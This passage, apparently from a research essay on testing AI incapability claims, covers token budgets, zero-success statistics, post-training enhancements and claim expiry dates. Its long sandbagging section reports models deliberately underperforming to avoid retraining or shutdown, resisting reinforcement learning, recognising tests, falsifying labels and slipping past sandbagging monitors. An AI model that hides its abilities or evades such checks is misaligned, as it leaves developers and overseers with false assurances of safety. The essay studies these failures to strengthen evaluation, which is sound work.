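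### What larger token budgets revealed

Testers cap the token budget to keep tests affordable and comparable. The cap did little harm with older models, which tended to lose track of what they were doing or repeat their mistakes. Longer attempts mostly cost more without succeeding more often.

AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released from November 2025 gained more from larger budgets of tokens or turns than earlier models did. Each ran part of its private collection of cyber exercises on models from before and during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. To let the models work for that long, AISI used a tool that compresses the record of their earlier work. The older models also improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones were still improving at the highest budgets. The newer models could make good use of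 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's exercises only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, and the last few points took the most tokens to gain. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. It warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffolding.

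The effect was also large in longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the 32-step corporate network attack and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

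At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the corporate network, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22. In April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps when it had up to 100 million tokens. The later Mythos Preview averaged 22, and its results were still rising at the limit. AISI later said that no model it tested had finished this attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A team that stopped every run at 10 million would therefore not have seen any model finish the attack, however many runs it made.

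Hacking could be a special case, because a model often gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues therefore looked at other subjects too, in a June 2026 paper covering up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and reused AISI's earlier results for the two hacking benchmarks.

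The researchers kept the method simple so that others could repeat it. All six models had the same scaffolding, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, and automatic summaries of their earlier work. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if it kept submitting the same one. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right (or, on the medical test, its score). In the other, it received no feedback. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

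| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

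Results varied widely between models on the first two benchmarks, despite the single average given for each, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. On the short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

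On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25 points when it received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it did not. If real users can check the model's work, a test without feedback will underestimate what they could achieve with it.

McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound, because they used one general scaffold and none of the more elaborate search methods. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. Testing a new model with an old budget may therefore miss more of its ability than the same budget missed of its predecessor's.

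AISI also found a rough way to judge whether a token budget is large enough. It compared the time skilled people needed for 211 software tasks and 78 cyber exercises with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in those two fields. Still, if the feared attack would take an expert a week, a failure at 50 million tokens is very weak evidence that the model can't do it, because it probably ran out of budget long before it could have finished.

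### How the budget changes the apparent pace of progress

AISI measures progress in hacking by time horizon, which here means the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI used the cap to make models comparable. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

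When AISI later estimated horizons at different budgets, the best models' horizon rose from roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Even the longer doubling times are much shorter than 4.7 months, presumably because the comparison covers only the past year's models, including GPT-5.5, which had already beaten the earlier trend.

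These numbers are uncertain. In May, the longest exercise in the collection would have taken an expert about 12 hours, and only six would have taken eight hours or more. Unless AISI has added longer exercises since, a 14-hour horizon is extrapolated beyond anything the models attempted. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because it appears both in individual models and in the overall trend.

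When a developer argues that a model lacks an ability, testing with a small budget makes the model's failure look more reassuring than it is, through two errors that compound. The test is more likely to miss an ability the model has. And if the developer estimates the new model's chance of being capable from a trend measured with small budgets, that starting estimate will be too low.

### When more computing does not help

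On HealthBench, though, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as in coding and hacking, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. If that is right, small budgets understate ability less in tests of medical or biological advice than in tests of hacking. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffolding or the marking could also explain the HealthBench result. On the same benchmark, splitting the computing among ten attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, so one long attempt had not shown everything the models could do.

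More reasoning can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two small open models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and fell when the models had more. McFadyen and colleagues also noticed that models on HealthBench often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Their main results count the best answer in an attempt, which is generous unless the user can recognise it.

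Older models often gain little from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the later ones. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model has every ability its predecessor had, or that a task an old model failed is harder than the ones the new model has passed.

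All this is a reason to test at several budgets and use the best result, rather than the result from the largest budget. Testing this way also helps developers support an incapability claim. If performance is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a minimum. If performance levels off at a low score well before the limit, more computing probably would not have helped. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off in this way on the corporate network attack, where it had up to 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows. However, levelling off is evidence about only one set-up, because a model may be stuck for lack of a tool rather than a lack of tokens.

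### What zero successes can show

Suppose the testers choose a good set-up and a large budget, and the model fails every time. How often might it succeed when users run it?

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. After ten failures in ten attempts, the limit is about 26%. When *n* is large, it is close to 3/*n*.

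| Failures in a row | Highest true success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 45% |
| 10 | about 26% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

Five failures in a row are compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time. Even 300 leave open a success rate of 1%, which can matter if users make many attempts. At that rate, the chance of failing 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if every test attempt fails and a user makes as many attempts as the testers did, the test cannot rule out that the user is 95% likely to succeed at least once.

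To do better, testers need many more attempts than the user. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a user who tries 300 times has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once. The true success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.017%, and the testers would need to fail about 17,500 times in a row. At $10 per attempt, that would cost about $175,000 for one task.

These figures assume that attempts are independent, meaning each has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Real attempts often aren't. If all 100 of the testers' attempts used a prompt that the model misunderstood, a user with a better prompt might succeed at once. Users can also learn from each failure and improve their chances by changing their approach. But if the model lacks some knowledge that the task requires, a user's 300 attempts may all fail for the same reason, and the 95% figure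 is then too high.

Testers can learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got. A model that never gets past the fourth of 32 steps in 100 attempts has the same score as one that repeatedly fails at the last step. But the developer has a much better case for calling the first model incapable, provided that it also fails at the later steps when testers help it past the fourth.

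## Checking that the model is not failing on purpose

The calculations so far assume that the model is trying to succeed. If it is deliberately holding back, which is called sandbagging, even thousands of failures are weak evidence about what it can do.

Sandbagging and underelicitation can produce the same low score. A better set-up, such as better tools, will usually fix underelicitation. It may make no difference to a sandbagging model, which already has what it needs to give a better answer and deliberately gives a worse one.

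In the simplest case, a developer or user tells the model to do badly, perhaps in a hidden part of the prompt. A company might do this to avoid stricter safeguards. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions from regulators. Outside testers can largely rule this out if they control everything the model reads.

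Training can also make a model do badly under certain conditions, whether or not anyone intends it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gives the example of a developer who uses a shallow method to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The model may stop showing the knowledge without losing it. Training a model not to refuse openly could have a similar effect if the model instead learns to give poor answers without saying so.

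Finally, the model may deliberately underperform because it has inferred that a low score serves some aim, such as avoiding retraining or keeping dangerous information from the user. Controlling the prompt and auditing the training data give less protection here, because the model can do this without anyone prompting or training it to.

### Why more testing may not help

To sandbag well, a model has to recognise a test, work out which score would suit it, and make convincing mistakes. Some incapability claims are about these same kinds of abilities. A developer might, for example, cite failed tests of deception and planning as evidence that its model cannot deceive people or plan in secret. But the failures are good evidence only if the model was not deceiving the testers. Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme did not prove that the model wasn't sandbagging, and Anthropic's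 2026 claim about its models' covert capabilities has the same problem.

Claims about a model's ability in biology or hacking are not circular in this way, since a model could be good at recognising tests and still know little virology. But abilities tend to improve together, so a model strong enough to be dangerous is also more likely to be able to hide its strength.

Repeating the same tests does not rule out that a model is failing on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 70% chance of being capable, that 5% of capable models would sandbag (hide their ability) on every test, and that the tests never miss a capable model that tries. If the model fails, there is still about a 10% chance that it is capable. A hundred more tests of the same kind would not change that figure, because sandbagging keeps their miss rate at 5%. If a different kind of check exposed half of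 the sandbagging models and did not flag this one, the chance would fall to about 5.5%.

Such checks are hard to build because testers seldom know what the model would have scored if it had tried, and a deliberate wrong answer looks much like a genuine mistake. If a model lies about a fact, testers can look the fact up. Sandbagging is harder to spot, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, because it means performing below a true ability that the testers may not know.

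### Models that researchers made to hide their abilities

Most evidence about sandbagging comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to do it. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to believe that high ability would lead to unlearning or shutdown, according to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026). *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) recounts that the models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. Van der Weij's group also trained models to hide particular abilities. A model that scores normally on general tests may therefore still be failing tests of dangerous abilities on purpose.

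Earlier in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues asked how easily testers could recover a hidden ability. They built password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to prove that the ability is still there. They then tried to recover it without the password, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

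Fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one ability often unlocked others, even ones locked behind different passwords. But when the examples came from a weak model, the locked model outperformed that model yet still fell short of its own hidden ability, regardless of the number of examples.

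Those researchers already knew that their models were sandbagging, whereas Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether people could detect it without being told. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. The team trained two of them, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate a related model about a ninth of the size. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of the five, and then 80 more in which it could train them.

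| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging | Estimate once training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right about one of the five models, Oak, and partly for the wrong reason, since it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging. It reported that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. In the second phase, it was right about two models. The game's rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, and one game with five models is far too small a sample to estimate a detection rate.

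Fine-tuning explains most of the improvement. One correct example per task raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the blue team changed its mind. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it afterwards, a single example raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

Examples of correct answers are not always available, so developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. A model could resist this training by never making a good attempt, which would leave nothing to strengthen. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to hide programming or biology ability whenever the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. The model passed about 20% of the checks on its code when the sign was present, compared with about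 65% when it was absent.

Reinforcement learning did not restore programming ability in the models trained most strongly to hide it. In biology, accuracy on the "test" questions fell even though the training rewarded correct answers, while the same model improved on questions without the sign. Instructions alone were much less durable. On another programming benchmark, a model that was only prompted to underperform returned to full performance within 100 training steps. Jang and colleagues also found that resistance was harder to sustain on tasks that gave partial credit, because some attempts then score slightly higher than others and training can reinforce the better ones.

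### Whether released models hold back unprompted

These experiments show that a hidden ability can survive a lot of testing, but the researchers put the behaviour there, so the results are not evidence that any company's model is hiding an ability.

The first well-known evidence of that second kind came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In December 2024 it reported that some leading models strategically underperformed without being told to, behaviour that *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes as spontaneous. But Apollo had written artificial scenarios in which the model had something to gain by deceiving people. The results are therefore evidence of what models may do when they find a motive, but not of how often they find one.

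Jang and colleagues tested how much prompting it takes to make released models underperform on purpose. They asked the models biology questions and varied how much they told them about the supposed training. When the researchers explained the situation, encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave answers they knew were wrong to avoid revealing harmful information.

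In a second experiment, 12 models had to discover the situation by reading files. They deliberately underperformed to avoid retraining 23.3% of the time with the fullest information and 17.9% of the time with the least. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. The 17.9% rate is some evidence against that conclusion, but even the sparsest files described the training, and another AI model classified the behavior by reading the models' reasoning. Many of the models thought about the training but did nothing about it.

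Deliberately wrong answers deserve more attention than they usually get. A model that hides what it knows about virology to protect the public spoils a virology test as much as one that hides it to protect itself, and developers train their models to care about protecting the public. *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI detects open refusals and counts them as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit on ability. That works only for answers that the detector recognises as refusals.

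Newer models could probably sandbag well if they tried. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors built to detect sandbagging missed it when the company prompted its own model to underperform. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked.

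Other results are more reassuring. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research by Astra and found none. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Falsifying labels is different from hiding an ability, but the lower rate suggests that the newer model is less inclined to corrupt its work. There is little evidence that released models hide dangerous abilities in ordinary capability tests. But if OpenAI is right that it would miss covert sandbagging, there would be little evidence even if models were doing it, so the lack of evidence should not reassure anyone much.

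### When a model knows it is taking a test

A model that hides an ability only during tests must be able to recognise them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it has become common. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when Anthropic was testing it. A year later, Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra and found that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

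Realistic tests reduce models' awareness of being tested but don't eliminate it. OpenAI recreated 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' real work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported still more signs of awareness, as Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes. All these figures count only awareness that the model put in writing, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

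A model's awareness that it is being tested most undermines tests of how it tends to behave. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that when testers stage an opportunity to misbehave, a model's good conduct may be unreliable evidence if it knows it is being tested. Apollo said much the same about Astra's low rates of misbehaviour. Awareness is less of a problem for capability tests, because a model that knows it is being tested may try harder, as students usually do in exams. It undermines these tests only when the model also has a reason to do badly. The model is most likely to have such a reason in tests for dangerous capabilities, since companies publish what happens to models that score too high.

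### How well the checks work

Any method of detecting sandbagging must also be tested. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers build one sandbagging model and measure how well the detector tells it apart from an honest one. A detector can pass that test and still miss a model that hides its ability differently.

The easiest check is to read what the model writes. Jang and colleagues' models reasoned openly about underperforming, so an AI monitor that read their reasoning caught them easily. A monitor that saw only their final answers also distinguished them well from smaller, honest models. But Taylor and colleagues' investigators spent many hours on Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to hide in different ways. Jang and colleagues' models learned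 from examples of a model following instructions to do badly, whereas Cedar learned to make the mistakes that a weaker model really makes. In an easier trial game, one sandbagger that had learned from instructed underperformance sometimes made obviously intentional errors.

Monitoring the reasoning therefore works only if the model needs to think in writing about holding back. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, builds a safety argument on this requirement. The developer shows that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, then monitors what the model writes. But the first step is itself an incapability claim, and Schulz concedes that sandbagging could be a critical weakness in tests of whether a model can disguise its reasoning.

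The requirement is also getting harder to meet. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, which suggests that complicated schemes would still leave a trace. But a model doesn't need a complicated scheme to get a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose, so monitoring is more likely to help with long tasks, where the model would have to plan a believable failure over many steps.

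Testers can also compare the model's score with what they would expect from weaker models, its predecessors or the amount of computing that went into it. A large model that does worse than a small one looks suspicious. This check needs a reliable expectation, and in the auditing game a wrong one misled the investigators. Yew was just a copy of the small model that the blue team was using as its honest reference, padded to look larger. The investigators expected more of it, found its ordinary mistakes suspicious and put the chance of sandbagging at 95%. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, so one disappointing result is weak evidence of sandbagging. The check can also miss real sandbagging, because a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one will look normal for a model of that strength unless a trend predicts a better score.

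In a related idea from neuropsychology, a score well below chance on a multiple-choice test suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them, since someone who does not know them should score about as well as chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models did not show this pattern when told to underperform. They tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the right answer. The favoured position can itself be a clue, but a more capable model could match both the scores and the answer pattern of an honest one.

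The next two checks need access to the model's weights. Probes are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Testers train them on examples of the model being honest and dishonest, and have to hope that sandbagging produces activity similar to that in the dishonest examples. In the first phase of the auditing game, probes gave the best evidence and pointed clearly to Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on it. The probes also raised false alarms when honest Baobab used double negatives, and they detected no more deception in Oak when it was hiding its ability than when it was not. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further work in which probes varied between models and generalised poorly from one kind of deception to another.

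The other method adds small random changes to the weights. This should lower the score of a model that is not sandbagging, but it may disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform, so that its score briefly rises. Jang and colleagues saw such a rise, but Taylor and colleagues found the effect too weak to rely on. The best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where their models were sandbagging, and 1.04 times on tasks where they were not. In models that had only been prompted to sandbag, the score typically doubled. The method also needs many runs at different noise levels, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks.

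### The argument from supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on correct answers, has the best record of any check. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it can avoid improving by never making a good one. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the developer's answers more likely, whatever the model would have preferred to write. To hold back, the model would have to keep its weights from changing in the intended way, or learn the examples without letting them affect its other answers. Nobody has shown that current models can do this deliberately. So if a model still fails new problems after training on good examples of the same task, the developer has strong evidence that it lacks the ability.

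The experiments support this. In the auditing game, one example of a task unlocked every sandbagging model on that task. Jang and colleagues brought accuracy on biology questions back up from 80% to 98% with ten steps of supervised training, where reinforcement learning had failed. On the programming task, about 100 steps were enough even for the model that was hardest to unlock. The researchers took the examples for that task from a smaller model and kept only its good answers, so the model supplying the examples need not be better than the one being trained if someone can tell which answers are right.

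Fine-tuning is a poor way to detect sandbagging, because it improves honest models too. Baobab, an honest model, gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions, which helped convince the blue team that it was sandbagging. Fine-tuning also raised Oak's hacking score by more than the 13 or so points Oak had been hiding. These errors are tolerable for an incapability claim, because the developer only needs to know how high the score goes, and an overestimate leads to more caution. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using fine-tuning to remove any sandbagging rather than to detect it.

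A developer who fine-tunes a model to check for sandbagging on a dangerous task needs correct examples of that task or a very close proxy. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its results on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any hidden ability either. Fine-tuning on harmless programming problems therefore does not rule out sandbagging on dangerous ones.

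Nobody can write example answers for some tasks, such as a year of original research. If the model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available teacher, Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that training will recover only part of it. Taylor and colleagues add that examples from another model may disrupt a reasoning model's thinking and lower its score for a reason unrelated to deliberate failure. The argument is strongest for short tasks with known answers, which leading models already do well.

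The models in these experiments also differ from the ones that worry people. A password-locked model underperforms because it was trained to, and it has no stake in the outcome. A model with aims of its own might do well on any problem it suspected was part of its training, to avoid further changes, and keep underperforming elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues accept that their models may have been easier to unlock because of this difference.

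The argument would fail if somebody found a model that had the ability to do a task, was trained on many correct examples of it, and still failed new problems of the same kind. The ability would need independent proof, such as a password that unlocks it or correct answers in the model's private reasoning, because otherwise the training might have taught the model too little. The finding would be most damaging to the argument if nobody had trained the model to resist. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial example, a model trained to withhold software flaws that kept doing so after light fine-tuning but stopped after more.

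Given that result, a report that a model still failed after fine-tuning means little unless the developer also gives the amount of training, the source of the examples and the score on problems the model had not seen. A developer can also test its procedure by hiding an ability in a copy of the model and checking whether the same fine-tuning brings it back. If the fine-tuning does not restore the ability in the copy, the original model's failure after fine-tuning is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

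## Setting how long the claim stays valid

Suppose the model tried its best, the testers drew out everything it could do, and it still failed. The incapability claim is then true on the day of the test, but a company may rely on it for months, during which it can become false in two ways. Users may get more out of the same weights by adding better tools, scaffolding, memory, fine-tuning or more computing. Or the developer may release a successor and apply the old result to it until the next scheduled test.

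A developer can allow for later improvements to a fixed model, such as added tools, by requiring a wide margin in the first test. A wide margin helps much less with a successor, which may be better at everything even without added tools. For successors, the developer has to decide when to test again.

### What the same weights can do later

Researchers call improvements made after a model's main training run "post-training enhancements". In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They compared these by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If an enhanced model trained with compute *C* performs as well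 as an ordinary one trained with *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

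Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some methods made the model about 100 times as expensive to run. Many people who couldn't pay to train a leading model can therefore afford to improve one.

The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments, and researchers who publish a technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. One calculation produced a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Many gains were also narrow, like those from a calculator, which helps with little besides arithmetic.

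METR (2024) measured such gains on 195 fairly easy tasks for AI agents. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them. OpenAI's post-training had raised this to 30% by June 2023. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

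These results suggest that most of the gain comes from the first competent round of tuning. If so, later tuning is less of a risk for a developer that tests a finished model than for one that tests an early version. But METR expected that a lot more improvement was possible. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and its tasks were not specifically dangerous.

The result may also be out of date. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but the AI Security Institute's token-budget studies found that models released since November 2025 were still improving at 50 million. A developer therefore cannot assume that extra computing would help newer models as little as it helped GPT-4.

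A model's performance can also depend on its access to the target. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a test by XBOW, a security company, of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds software flaws. Removing access to the running system hurt the model's performance more than removing the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. A test that provides only source code would therefore understate what the same model could do for an attacker with a working copy of the target.

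It is hard to predict how quickly such gains will add up. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up to the 2023 review, tries to do this for risk assessments but acknowledges a lot of guesswork.

### A new version under an old result

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial attack, getting stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned against treating this as evidence that the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment.

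The AI Security Institute then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. By May, the institute had reported that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. It also finished the 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, up from three. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also given the newer checkpoint to its partners.

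Anyone who had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could not carry out this attack would have been proved wrong within weeks. But the model may not have improved in that time. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, and the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get all three successes by luck about one time in ten. The newer version's better results on the corporate network make a real improvement more likely. But if the difference was luck, the April version could already carry out the attack, and the claim was false from the start.

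AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. An incapability claim should therefore name the exact checkpoint the testers used. A claim about "Mythos Preview" would have seemed to cover both versions.

Named successors can differ even more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Opus 4.5 could complete, roughly half the time, software tasks that take a person about five hours, while the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. A company that released models at that pace and tested every six months could release two successors before it noticed that the old result no longer applied.

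A developer also can't count on outsiders to notice when the claim stops being valid. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that METR may skip some releases.

### Current rates of progress

To decide when to test again, a developer needs to estimate how fast models are improving. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR finds by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a skilled person. The calculation below uses the horizon at a 50% chance of success, while AISI usually uses 80%.

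In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put METR's doubling time at about 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, spring 2026 | Software | 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview |
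| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | about 3.6 months |

AISI's February estimate of the doubling time was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Within a few months, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still exceeded the estimated trend by a wide margin, which shows that a trend can fit existing data well and predict the next model poorly.

### Working out an expiry date

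If progress continues at a steady rate, the time left before models reach a threshold is

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon).

Suppose testers measure a horizon of 10 hours and the developer has set the threshold at 40 hours. The horizon must double twice to reach the threshold, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the claim expires after about 7.2 months.

Suppose the test understated the model's ability by half. The true horizon is then 20 hours, so only one doubling remains and the claim expires after about 3.6 months.

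| Doubling time | Test was accurate | Test understated ability by half |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |

If a developer understates a system's ability by half, the expiry date will be one doubling time too late, however far away the threshold is. The choice of trend matters as much. A developer who made this calculation in November 2025 with AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time would have set an expiry date in March 2027. Three months later, the revised estimate would have moved that date to early September 2026.

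The measured horizon can also be wrong because it depends on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than other skilled people by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months, so the 7.2 months in the example could be anywhere from about 3 to 11.5 months. Some of this error would cancel out if the developer used the same people's times to set the threshold.

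For the longest tasks, a test may not support an expiry date. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A threshold at four times the central estimate, or 48 hours, would fall inside that interval, so a developer could not be confident that the model was below the threshold even on the day of the test.

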